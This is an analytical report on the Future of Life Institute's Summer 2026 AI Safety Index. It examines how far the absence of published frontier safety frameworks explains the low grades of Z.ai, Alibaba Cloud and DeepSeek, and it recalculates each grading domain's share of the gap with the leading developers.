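# How far missing frontier safety frameworks explain Chinese AI developers' low safety grades

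## The grades, the developers and the missing document

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a report card on how nine AI developers handle the dangers of their own products. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index about twice a year, and a panel of outside experts assigns the grades. In the Summer 2026 edition, published in July, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the top three places. Three Chinese developers, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), Alibaba Cloud (which makes the Qwen models) and DeepSeek, finished far below them. The institute's first recommendation to each of the three was to publish a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities the developer tests its models for, what level of capability requires it to act, and what it will then do.

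None of the three had published such a policy when the panel received its evidence. How much of the gap in grades between them and the leading three does the missing policy explain?

| Developer | Country | Overall score | Grade | Published framework on 3 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | UK/US | 2.01 | C | Yes |
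| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | F | Yes |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | No |

The scores are American grade points, with an A+ worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, and so on down to 0 for an F. The institute printed OpenAI's grade as a C in its table and a C+ in its text, but the score is 2.28 in both places. The leading three developers average 2.32 and the three Chinese developers average 0.74. The gap to explain is therefore 1.58 points, roughly the difference between a C+ and a D-.

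In its Winter 2025 report, the Future of Life Institute (2025) had already described a "substantial gap" between the top three and a next tier of xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, though it thought recent steps by some of these companies might help close it. In this edition, Meta moved up, Z.ai fell from a D to a D-, DeepSeek fell from a D to an F, and Alibaba Cloud kept the same grade.

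### What a frontier safety framework contains

Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, and a frontier safety framework is a developer's published plan for them. The plan centers on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that require stated safeguards or a halt once a model reaches them. A safeguard is any measure that reduces harm, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its use, or protecting its weights, the file of numbers needed to run it.

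DeepSeek posted its own policy on 3 December 2026, too late to affect the Summer 2026 grades. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), the policy covers four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer a model or shut it down. In each area, DeepSeek compares an unreleased model with existing ones and assigns the unreleased model to one of three levels.

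A model at level L1 is weaker than the strongest open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anybody can download. DeepSeek may put an L1 model into service and publish its weights if it passes the applicable safety assessment. A model reaches L2 when it matches the best open-weight model. DeepSeek must then analyse how close the model comes to the company's red lines, reduce the risk and obtain approval. At L3, the model matches or beats the frontier models that their makers offer only through controlled channels, such as a website. DeepSeek may publish the weights of an L3 model only if an assessment shows a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red lines, and the finding has been put in writing. If the risk is unacceptable, the release does not go ahead. The threshold is therefore frontier-level ability in an area such as cyberattacks, and the safeguard is withholding the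 weights until DeepSeek has shown the margin.

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek assigns levels area by area, regardless of overall benchmark rank. A model could therefore be at L1 for biology and L3 for cyberattacks, and the cyber result alone would trigger the L3 condition. If DeepSeek plans to open a model, it must also test that model without the protections that run on its own servers. 刘 (2026), writing in Chinese for Yicai in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that this is because those protections do not come with the weights, and the company has much less control over how people use the weights once they are released.

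These thresholds are relative, which is a weakness. L3 moves whenever a rival releases something better, so a model that DeepSeek would have to hold back this winter might pass as L2 a year later while being just as dangerous. The red lines are meant to be fixed, but DeepSeek says that they rest mainly on expert judgement and on an emerging international discussion, according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report. American developers have a similar problem. The Future of Life Institute found that thresholds in the published frameworks are rarely quantitative.

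Besides setting thresholds, a full framework should explain how the developer looks for risks, how it will keep them down over a model's life, and who has the authority to say no. DeepSeek has given that authority to an ethics committee, which must approve the release of weights for any model at L2 or L3. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, security, legal, policy and other teams. Most will therefore be company employees, though the committee may invite outside experts when necessary.

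### How the panel arrives at a grade

The panel grades each developer in six domains, on 37 indicators in all. An indicator is one item of evidence, such as whether the developer pays outsiders to find flaws in its models.

| Domain | Indicators | What the panel grades |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities in current flagship models, and outside checks on those tests |
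| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmark results, protections against misuse, privacy, incidents and military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | The published framework |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Strategy and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Company structure and protection for whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Openness about models, risks and incidents, and conduct towards regulators |

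The third of these (the framework domain) is the only one in which the published framework itself is assessed. The Seoul commitments, voluntary pledges from May 2024 whose signatories promised to publish a framework, are also one of the ten indicators under Information Sharing.

The institute's staff compile a set of grading sheets for each domain from public documents, press reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey of the companies. For the Summer 2026 edition, they stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and gave the sheets to the reviewers the same day. Each reviewer then gave letter grades in the domains they know, using absolute standards and no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then took the unweighted average of the six domain scores as the overall score. It keeps individual reviewers' grades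 confidential.

The panel's seven members were Stuart Russell of Berkeley, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal, Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, Robert Trager of Oxford, Sneha Revanur of the advocacy group Encode, and Yi Zeng of Renmin University, who is also founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Zeng was the only member based in China.

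Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panelists share its worries. Such a panel may well grade every developer harshly, but this would distort the comparison between Chinese and American developers only if the panel also gave particular weight to written plans for catastrophe, which American developers produce more of. That is possible, but hard to check because the individual grades are confidential.

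Mistral made a different complaint, telling Axios that the institute's approach penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can build in the safety controls their own setting requires. The three Chinese developers also release open weights, so if Mistral is right, some of their shortfall comes from how they distribute models and would remain even if they wrote a framework.

### Who had a framework, and when

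On 3 June 2026, five of the nine developers had a frontier safety framework. The Future of Life Institute (2025) had listed the titles in November 2025: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. In a separate check, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that all five companies had signed the Seoul commitments. The four developers without a framework were DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. Mistral, a French company and the only one of the four that is not Chinese, finished last.

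DeepSeek left that group on 3 December 2026. The document it posted is a summary of its policy, but it names the dangerous capabilities, sets levels and attaches consequences to them, as a frontier safety framework must. It is unclear whether DeepSeek will keep to it. 刘 doubts that companies can be relied on to enforce voluntary safety promises when these conflict with commercial interests, and DeepSeek has yet to show how it would apply the L3 rule to a model it badly wants to release. Still, statements that DeepSeek has no framework are now out of date, and its F is for the company as it stood in June.

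No comparable policy from Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud had surfaced by early December 2026, nor one from Moonshot or MiniMax, two Chinese developers outside the index. Several Chinese companies had taken individual safety measures, however. In August Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model on safety grounds. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given that reason for such a delay, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.ai also said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Actualno reports that Alibaba and Tencent released advanced models with reduced ability to help in cyberattacks, and the newsletter AI Safety in China noted in late October that Moonshot had curbed cyber offence in its Kimi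 models. With a framework as well as these safeguards, outsiders would have known beforehand what test results would make the company take such a step, and what it would do the next time.

Two other Chinese documents have confusingly similar names. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that the panel does not grade, has a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory's assessment of frontier risks. TC260, a Chinese standards committee, issued the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 in September 2026. Neither framework is a binding policy that DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud has set for itself.

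The grades have not changed since July. On 2 December 2026 the Future of Life Institute's home page still listed the Summer 2026 edition of the index.

### Two versions of the claim

In its first recommendation to each of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, the Future of Life Institute wrote that "the company has no published framework". Readers of the index could easily conclude that the missing frameworks caused the Chinese developers' low grades.

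The strong claim is that the missing framework explains most of the gap, which means more than 0.79 of the 1.58 points. Some of this would be a direct effect in the framework domain, where the panel has no framework to read. The direct effect cannot account for that much by itself, because one domain out of six can add at most 0.72 points to an overall score (4.3 divided by 6). The rest would have to come from an indirect effect, in which a developer with no framework also produces less of the evidence that the panel grades in other domains. There is some reason to expect this, because a framework commits a developer to run certain tests, and a developer that has promised no tests has less to report. The leading three also document their tests with reference to their frameworks.

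The weak form of the claim is that the missing framework is one cause among several. Cumming (2025) took roughly this view in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's announcement of the Winter 2025 edition. He wrote that top performers and stragglers were divided on risk assessment, information sharing and safety frameworks, and he attributed the gap to limited disclosure, weak evidence of systematic safety work and patchy evaluation. Some of the Chinese developers' other failings have little to do with a framework. For example, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, and the institute told all three developers to set up and publicise a whistleblower policy.

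Other evidence fits more than one explanation. Actualno reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies and found published safety test results for only 3.6% of them, about 31 models. A defender of the strong claim would attribute this to the indirect effect, since hardly any companies published tests when none had promised to. But it is just as plausible that a company which says little about safety will publish neither test results nor a framework. In that case, the missing framework is a symptom of the company's reticence, and writing one would do little for the other grades.

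xAI is an awkward case for the strong claim, since it had a framework and still scored below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had none. DeepSeek could become a more direct test, because the next edition would be the first to grade it with a policy in place. That depends on the institute keeping it in the index. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when the institute chose its companies in April 2026, and the institute retained it for one more edition as an exception.

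## How the index grades a company that has no framework

In the framework domain, the panel grades a company's published policy, but a company without one can still score above an F. None of the three Chinese developers has a policy. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, one step below xAI, which has a framework, and DeepSeek received an F. The two D- grades came from signed pledges and safety teams, and are based on very little evidence.

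### Four indicators and one letter

The Future of Life Institute took the domain's four indicators from SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management and publishes its own ratings. SaferAI also shared the evidence it had collected on each framework, but the institute's panel did all the grading.

Risk identification covers how thoroughly a developer looks for ways its models could do damage. The minimum is to work through the dangers researchers have already described. The institute also looks for open-ended red teaming, in which testers attack a model without a fixed list of harms, and for threat modelling, in which a developer works out step by step how someone could use the model's help to cause a disaster.

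For risk analysis and evaluation, a developer should say how much risk it will tolerate and then choose two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator tracks how dangerous a model has become, such as its score on a test of hacking skill. A key control indicator tracks how well a safeguard works, such as the share of dangerous requests that a filter blocks. The institute wants developers to pair the two, so that if the hacking score passes a set value, the filter must reach a set standard. It argues that companies without such pairs end up improvising under pressure.

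Risk treatment covers controls on access to the model, protections against misuse and accidents after release, and positive evidence that the model is safe. The developer should also keep measuring the risks and these safeguards from training onwards. For risk governance, reviewers look at who is responsible for each risk, who can overrule them, whether anyone audits the process, whether staff can report problems without retaliation, and how much of this the company makes public.

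The grading sheet divides the four indicators into 13 rows, but reviewers do not mark the rows or the indicators separately. Because the indicators have no fixed weights, one reviewer could give the most weight to thresholds while another focused mainly on who has the power to stop a release. The institute accepts that this freedom is in tension with consistency across the panel. Nobody outside the panel can work out how much a given row counted, either.

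The institute gave the reviewers a scale to keep their grading roughly consistent. The right-hand column shows each developer's grade.

| Grade | What the grade means | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| A | Comprehensive framework with clear thresholds, safeguards and accountability | None |
| B | Robust framework with defined thresholds and oversight, and minor gaps | Anthropic (B-) |
| C | Basic framework that outlines risks and safeguards but lacks clear thresholds or detail on governance | OpenAI (C+), Google DeepMind (C), Meta (C-) |
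| D | Weak framework, vague on risks and safeguards, with poorly defined governance | xAI (D), Z.ai (D-), Alibaba Cloud (D-) |
| F | No credible framework | DeepSeek, Mistral |

On a literal reading of the scale, a developer with no framework gets an F and one with a weak framework gets a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no framework, so at least some of the reviewers must have graded them more leniently than the scale allows.

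### What the reviewers saw

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each have their own column in the sheet, with details and page references from their policies. The three Chinese developers mostly share one column, headed "No Public Safety Framework". Under that heading, the institute named the Chinese AI Safety Commitments, which all three had signed. These are seven voluntary pledges from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry.

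In seven of the 13 rows, the institute filled the shared column with clauses from these pledges. It usually added a note that the companies had signed the pledges but had not published frameworks, and that the clauses were "just for reference". Another five rows contain only "not applicable" for all three companies. These rows cover searching for unknown risks, converting a risk tolerance into measurable thresholds, internal advice and challenge, audit, and oversight by a board or similar body.

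The three companies differ only in the remaining row, on safety culture. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud are marked "not applicable" there too. Z.ai, which had answered the institute's survey, reported a Safety Center with at least ten technical staff. They work on immediate product safety, including preventing jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's rules) and building classifiers that catch unsafe content.

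Many of the borrowed clauses do not really fit the rows where the institute entered them. Under threat modelling, it entered a pledge to run penetration tests, which look for weaknesses in a company's own computer systems. A company could do this well without asking how a terrorist might use its chatbot. Under monitoring against thresholds, the entry is a pledge to monitor and protect the software and hardware that AI systems run on. Under known risks, one of the two clauses is about testing a model's reasoning and its reliability in fields such as education, finance and law. The other, about the misuse of AI "in frontier fields", comes closest to the dangers that a frontier safety framework deals with, but does not name any of them.

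The sheet also omits that Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, noted that Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese frontier company to do so. For Mistral, which also has no framework, the institute filled the column with clauses from the Seoul commitments because Mistral had signed them. These clauses are much more specific than the Chinese ones. Signatories promise to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep the risk below those thresholds. A reviewer who relied on this sheet alone would not have known that Z.ai had made that promise.

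It is unclear whether this hurt Z.ai. A reviewer inclined to reward signatures might have graded it slightly higher, but Z.ai had promised at Seoul to publish a framework and had not done so two years later. Mistral still received an F even though its column was full of the Seoul clauses. In any case, the index counts the Seoul signature separately under Information Sharing.

### Three developers' entries on thresholds

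The difference between a framework and a pledge is clearest in the rows on thresholds. One row covers how much harm a developer considers too much. The next covers how the developer turns that limit into a rule for a particular model, and what the rule requires.

| | Anthropic | xAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm it sets out to prevent | More than 50 deaths in one incident, or $1 billion in damage | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | A pledge to define "realistic" risk baselines |
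| Threshold for a model | Two levels of capability for each of four risks, described in words | Numerical limits for biological and chemical weapons and for loss of control | Not applicable |
| What follows | A required safety argument for each level | Safeguards in general terms, with no link to the limits | Not applicable |
| Domain grade | B- | D | F |

Anthropic's entry draws on two documents. The figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion come from its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers its legal duties. Its Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" to mean something much worse, such as a threat to human survival. That policy also ties safeguards to particular capabilities. For example, if a model could help somebody make a known type of chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which guard against misuse and theft of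 the model's weights. If the model could help a state-backed team with moderate resources make a new type of weapon, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong across a wider range of uses.

Anthropic describes nearly all of these capabilities in words, so outsiders would struggle to prove that a model had reached one. Its chief executive also makes the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. These are among the weaknesses the institute found across the published frameworks, and they help explain why even the best framework earned only a B-.

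xAI's limits are numbers. For biological and chemical weapons, it tests its models on a set of harmless and restricted questions that it developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the limit applies to the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. But xAI ties the limit to no particular scenario, and does not explain which safeguards it would add or change if a model exceeded it. It also reserves the right to release a model whose benchmark results show a risk, on the grounds that the benefits may be greater.

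The institute repeatedly asks developers for quantitative thresholds. xAI does better than Anthropic on this point, yet its grade is five steps lower. The reviewers seem to have cared more about whether crossing a threshold would change what a company does. They noted that xAI names no decision-maker and no advisory, audit or oversight body, and called its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

DeepSeek does worst by that standard. It had promised to define baselines for risk, but the reviewers could not tell whether it had done so, what the baselines were, or what would happen to a model that didn't meet them. The policy DeepSeek posted in December 2026 would now fill both cells marked "not applicable", because its L3 rule includes a threshold and a consequence.

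### How two developers got a D- without a framework

The institute reports that developers without a framework received some credit for signing safety commitments, although one reviewer dismissed these as "generic and used only as a reference". Reviewers also raised the scores of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud slightly because they had dedicated safety teams.

Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had all signed the same pledges, so the pledges cannot explain why the first two finished above DeepSeek. The remaining possible explanation is the safety teams. In the first of the Chinese pledges, companies promise to set up a specialised team for risk assessment and safety governance, and to put a named person in charge of it. A team is therefore some evidence that a company has begun to keep that promise, and it is also relevant to risk governance, one of the four indicators.

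For Z.ai, this evidence is in the framework domain's own sheet. For Alibaba Cloud, the corresponding cell is marked "not applicable", so the reviewers must have found the information elsewhere. In another part of the report, the institute credits the company with a two-layered approach to safety, involving a team that works on the Qwen models and Alibaba's general security team. DeepSeek may have people doing similar work, but it did not answer the survey, and the reviewers would not have learned about them from this domain's sheet. The difference between a D- and an F may therefore depend as much on what the companies disclosed as on what safety work they were doing.

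An F may also include a little credit. The institute seems to round average scores down when it converts them to letters. Its results table lists an overall score of 2.28 as a C, although a C+ starts at 2.3, and xAI's 0.65 as an F, although a D- starts at 0.7. If the same rule applies within a domain, DeepSeek's F could mean any score from zero to 0.69. One or two reviewers could have given DeepSeek a D for its pledges without changing the letter.

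The single step between xAI and the two Chinese companies above DeepSeek is small enough to be noise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave xAI a D+ in this domain, slightly lower than in the summer. The panel probably graded the same text both times, because the summer sheet cites a version of xAI's framework dated 20 August 2025. Alibaba Cloud rose from an F to a D- without publishing a framework, while Z.ai stayed at D- and DeepSeek at F. One new member had joined the panel since the summer, and the reviewers may have changed their minds or become stricter. A one-step difference in this domain is therefore weak evidence of a difference between the companies, and xAI's thin framework earned barely more than the combination of a pledge and a safety team.

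The leading three companies' grades of B-, C+ and C are four to six steps above a D-, which is too large a gap for drift to explain.

### Documents that might stand in for a framework

China has many documents on AI risk, and one of them might serve the same purpose as a company framework. To do so, it would have to bind a named company, set thresholds, and state what the company will do when a model reaches them. There are four main candidates.

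| Document | Binds a named company? | Sets thresholds? | States what follows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI Safety Commitments | Signed by all three, but voluntary | No, companies define their own baselines | No |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | No | None in the institute's summary | Calls for strict control, with no stated trigger |
| National risk management standard | No, adoption is voluntary | No, organisations choose their own criteria | Organisations write their own plans |
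| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI) | No | Yes | Yes |

The Chinese AI Safety Commitments best meet the first criterion because companies signed them. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body connected to CAICT, released them in December 2024 with the signatures of 17 major companies, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* The summary of *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, presents them as industry self-regulation and lists Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent among the signatories. The Future of Life Institute says that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba signed in 2024.

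There is some doubt about which text the three companies signed. They joined in 2024, but the version on the institute's grading sheet is from July 2025, when CAICT and several partners launched a revised set of pledges at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity site, republished CAICT's announcement with the full text in Chinese and English. CAICT says there that the revision added material on preventing frontier risks and on international cooperation, but it does not list the companies that had agreed to the additions. The clause about misuse in frontier fields, which is the most relevant one on the sheet, may therefore not have been in the text the three companies signed. They may well have accepted it since, because CAICT says it intends to put the new version into practice with "signatory companies".

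Signatories pledge to manage risk from development through deployment, to red-team a model before they release or update it, to protect their data and infrastructure, and to tell the public about a model's limits. They also promise to set out their processes for identifying and reducing risks. A company that took this last promise seriously would have written much of a framework, but the pledges do not require it to publish what it wrote.

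They also don't specify what happens when a test goes badly. Companies promise to red-team a model before release but not to delay the release, and nothing in the text requires a halt. The Chinese phrase for "realistic" baselines means roughly baselines that fit practical needs, which is no stricter than the English. Each company can decide what those needs are and change its mind later.

The Chinese pledges resemble the promises that companies made internationally on teams, testing and transparency, but they contain no thresholds, which are central to the Seoul commitments. AI Frontiers describes the Chinese pledges as largely mirroring the international ones, which is wrong about thresholds. The omission matters for the grade because the panel mostly looks for thresholds and their consequences under risk analysis and evaluation.

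Enforcement is weak as well. Under the text, signatories accept the supervision of society, and CAICT says it will work with them on disclosure and on testing to verify what they have done. Neither version sets a penalty for breaking a promise. CAICT's requests may carry more weight than those of an ordinary trade body because it sits under a ministry, but how much more is hard to judge from outside.

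The month before the Shanghai conference, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that the event would be an early test of whether concrete commitments would follow from the China AI Safety and Development Association, the network behind the July pledges. It thought that the government backed the network mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions, and that Chinese leaders' immediate priority was economic growth through AI. The pledges partly met that test. They include frontier risks as a topic for assessment and research, but set no limits that a model may not exceed.

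The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is further from being a substitute. It is policy guidance that no authority can enforce in court, and it is not specific to any company. The institute's summary cites general principles of human control and traceability, and one article relevant to catastrophic risk. That article recommends strict control and full traceability of how people apply models, so that nobody can use advanced AI to develop or deploy weapons that can kill on a large scale. Its aim overlaps with that of the chemical and biological weapons thresholds in American frameworks, but it doesn't specify how capable a model must be before stricter control begins, or who decides. Version 3.0 came out too late for the panel to consider.

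The national risk management standard looks more promising at first, since its structure is close to the four indicators. It is a voluntary technical standard for judging how well an organisation manages AI risk. The institute's summary covers the following:

- under identification, whether the organisation uses suitable methods, recognises sources of risk that are specific to AI, and works out the possible consequences;
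- under treatment, whether it has a plan with responsibilities, deadlines and priorities, and staff with the technical knowledge to carry it out;
- under monitoring, how often it checks for risks, with what tools, and how quickly it responds;
- under governance, whether senior leaders set a policy and objectives, provide resources and assign duties.

An appendix lists sources of risk that Western frameworks also cover, including loss of control and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An organisation that fully met the standard would probably have something to report in most of the 13 rows.

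This standard, too, lacks a fixed threshold. Each organisation sets its own criteria for evaluating risks, so two companies could both comply with very different thresholds, and outsiders would not know either one unless the companies published them. The sheet also contains no evidence that DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud had adopted the standard. It shows what these companies could have done with Chinese guidance, but a reviewer cannot give them credit for that.

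The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is the only one of the four with real thresholds. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published it in 2025 as a template for developers. It sets yellow lines for early warning and red lines for unacceptable risks. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If it crosses a red line, the developer is to suspend development or deployment. The framework is similar in form to those published by Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but it binds none of the three Chinese developers, and the institute's sheet for this domain does not mention it.

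Chinese institutions had published the contents of a frontier safety framework in Chinese about a year before the panel met. The Shanghai AI Laboratory was also among the organisations that helped CAICT launch the revised pledges. DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud could have closed most of the gap in this domain by announcing that it would follow the laboratory's framework and naming who would enforce it, which would have been much less work than writing its own.

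### The case that the index undervalues Chinese rules

A defender of the Chinese companies could accept all of this and still argue that they lose marks in the framework domain for having a different relationship with their government. Frontier safety frameworks began as a form of self-regulation in countries where few laws applied to AI developers. In China the state issues rules and standards, and companies are used to answering to officials. A Chinese developer might do much of the same safety work but give the evidence only to regulators, so the panel cannot read it.

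The Future of Life Institute anticipated the objection and gave the reviewers summaries of the Chinese rules relevant to each domain, sorted into national laws, local regulations, voluntary standards, drafts and policy guidance. It hoped to reduce systematic bias by letting reviewers read the Chinese evidence in its own context, instead of assuming the American and European habit of voluntary self-governance and public documentation. It provided similar material on the European Union's code of practice and American state laws, and told reviewers to treat all of this as background, with no fixed effect on the grade.

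In the framework domain, though, the summaries contained few reasons to grade generously. For all four indicators, the institute recorded China's binding national laws as not applicable, so the tests that Chinese law requires before a model's release did not count here. The binding local rules it found were Shanghai's, which require a compliance review for high-risk AI products and services, and Shenzhen's, which require an advance assessment for high-risk applications. Neither applies to the three developers, because Z.ai is in Beijing and the other two are in Zhejiang province. Everything else was voluntary, so according to the summaries, no Chinese rule in this area required these companies to have thresholds.

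The contrast between Western self-regulation and Chinese law is out of date. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework match the definition of catastrophic risk in these statutes. Some of the gap in this domain therefore exists because the panel rewarded American companies for meeting legal requirements that China has not imposed. The law doesn't explain the whole gap, because Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, well before anyone required it.

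This is a better defense than the argument about regulators' files. If the companies' grades partly measure their countries' laws, a low grade is weaker evidence about a company's own attitude to safety. The institute nearly agrees, writing that the ratings of the three Chinese developers largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment. It means this as a criticism, because it wants companies to do more than regulators ask.

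Even so, any undervaluation is small. If a reviewer had treated the signed pledges as each company's own framework, the pledges would have earned a D, worth 1.0 on the institute's scale, because they are vague about risks and safeguards and define governance poorly. That would raise the scores of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in this domain by at most 0.3 points, and DeepSeek's by at most 1.0. Divided by six, these increases would add at most 0.05 and 0.17 points to the overall scores, compared with a gap of 1.58.

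A more generous reviewer might have assumed that the companies also followed the national standard in private and given them a C, the grade for a basic framework without clear thresholds. That would raise the overall scores of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud by up to 0.22 points and DeepSeek's by up to 0.33. But the reviewer would be grading these companies on unverified private conduct while grading Anthropic and OpenAI on what they had put in writing.

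## Recalculating the grades without the framework domain

The framework domain accounts for about a fifth of the gap between the leading three and the three Chinese developers in the Summer 2026 edition, down from about a quarter in Winter 2025. If the institute had left the domain out of the summer index, the gap would have been almost the same size, and all three Chinese developers would have kept their overall grades.

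Nobody appears to have published a calculation like this. The closest work, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), rates the frameworks of twelve developers and compares its ranking with the index's, but does not recalculate the index's grades. The figures below are original calculations from the institute's published grades.

People who build composite indices often remove or reweight a component to see how much the results depend on it. For example, the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which scores countries, tested how ranks changed when it left out one indicator at a time. It also tried equal weights and a different kind of average. These choices made a difference for a few countries, mainly in the middle of the ranking.

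### The domain grades in both editions

Only the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions cover all three Chinese developers. The summer grades are from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

| Summer 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | F | F | F |
| Current Harms | B- | C | C | C- | C- | D- |
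| Safety Frameworks | B- | C+ | C | D- | D- | F |
| Existential Safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F | F |
| Governance & Accountability | B | C | C- | F | D- | F |
| Information Sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D | D | D- |
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.47 |

The winter grades are from the Future of Life Institute's previous report.

| Winter 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
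|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | B | B | C+ | D+ | D | D |
| Current Harms | C+ | C- | C | D | D+ | D+ |
| Safety Frameworks | C+ | C+ | C+ | D- | F | F |
| Existential Safety | D | D | D | F | F | F |
| Governance & Accountability | B- | C+ | C- | D | D+ | D |
| Information Sharing | A- | B | C | C- | D+ | C- |
| Overall score | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.08 | 1.12 | 0.98 | 1.02 |

The Chinese developers come closest to the leading three in Current Harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud were one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the summer. Reviewers found Alibaba Cloud's benchmark results stronger than expected and credited the company for being open about its models' tendency to misbehave. DeepSeek did much worse on the benchmarks.

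All three Chinese developers got an F in Risk Assessment in the summer because they had published little or nothing that the reviewers could assess. The leading three developers had documented tests, outside testers and bug bounties (payments to people who report flaws).

Whistleblowing counts heavily toward the Governance & Accountability grade, and Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies with a published whistleblower policy. Google DeepMind had given the institute some details of its policy. Alibaba Cloud got a D- in this domain, the best of the three Chinese grades, even though reviewers faulted it for retaliating against a whistleblower in a sexual assault case.

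No company did well in Existential Safety. Reviewers said even the leading three had no explicit safety strategy, but graded them above the rest for their research and their support for outside researchers.

### How much of the gap lies in each domain

Because the overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, the overall gap between two groups of companies is the sum of the six domain gaps divided by six. Each domain's share is therefore:

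share of the gap = gap in that domain ÷ sum of the six domain gaps

For example, in the framework domain the leading three had a B-, a C+ and a C in the summer. These are worth 2.7, 2.3 and 2.0, and average 2.33. The Chinese developers' two D- grades and one F are worth 0.7, 0.7 and 0, and average 0.47. The gap between the unrounded averages is 1.87. The gaps in all six domains add up to 10.23, so the framework domain accounts for 18% of the total.

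| Domain | Winter 2025 gap | Share | Summer 2026 gap | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 1.67 | 21% | 2.30 | 22% |
| Governance & Accountability | 1.13 | 14% | 2.00 | 20% |
| Information Sharing | 1.33 | 17% | 2.00 | 20% |
| Safety Frameworks | 2.07 | 26% | 1.87 | 18% |
| Existential Safety | 1.00 | 13% | 1.20 | 12% |
| Current Harms | 0.80 | 10% | 0.87 | 8% |
| Sum of gaps | 8.00 | | 10.23 | |

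The framework domain had the largest gap of the six domains in the winter, but the fourth largest by the summer. The three largest winter gaps were in the domains that the Future of Life Institute singled out at the time.

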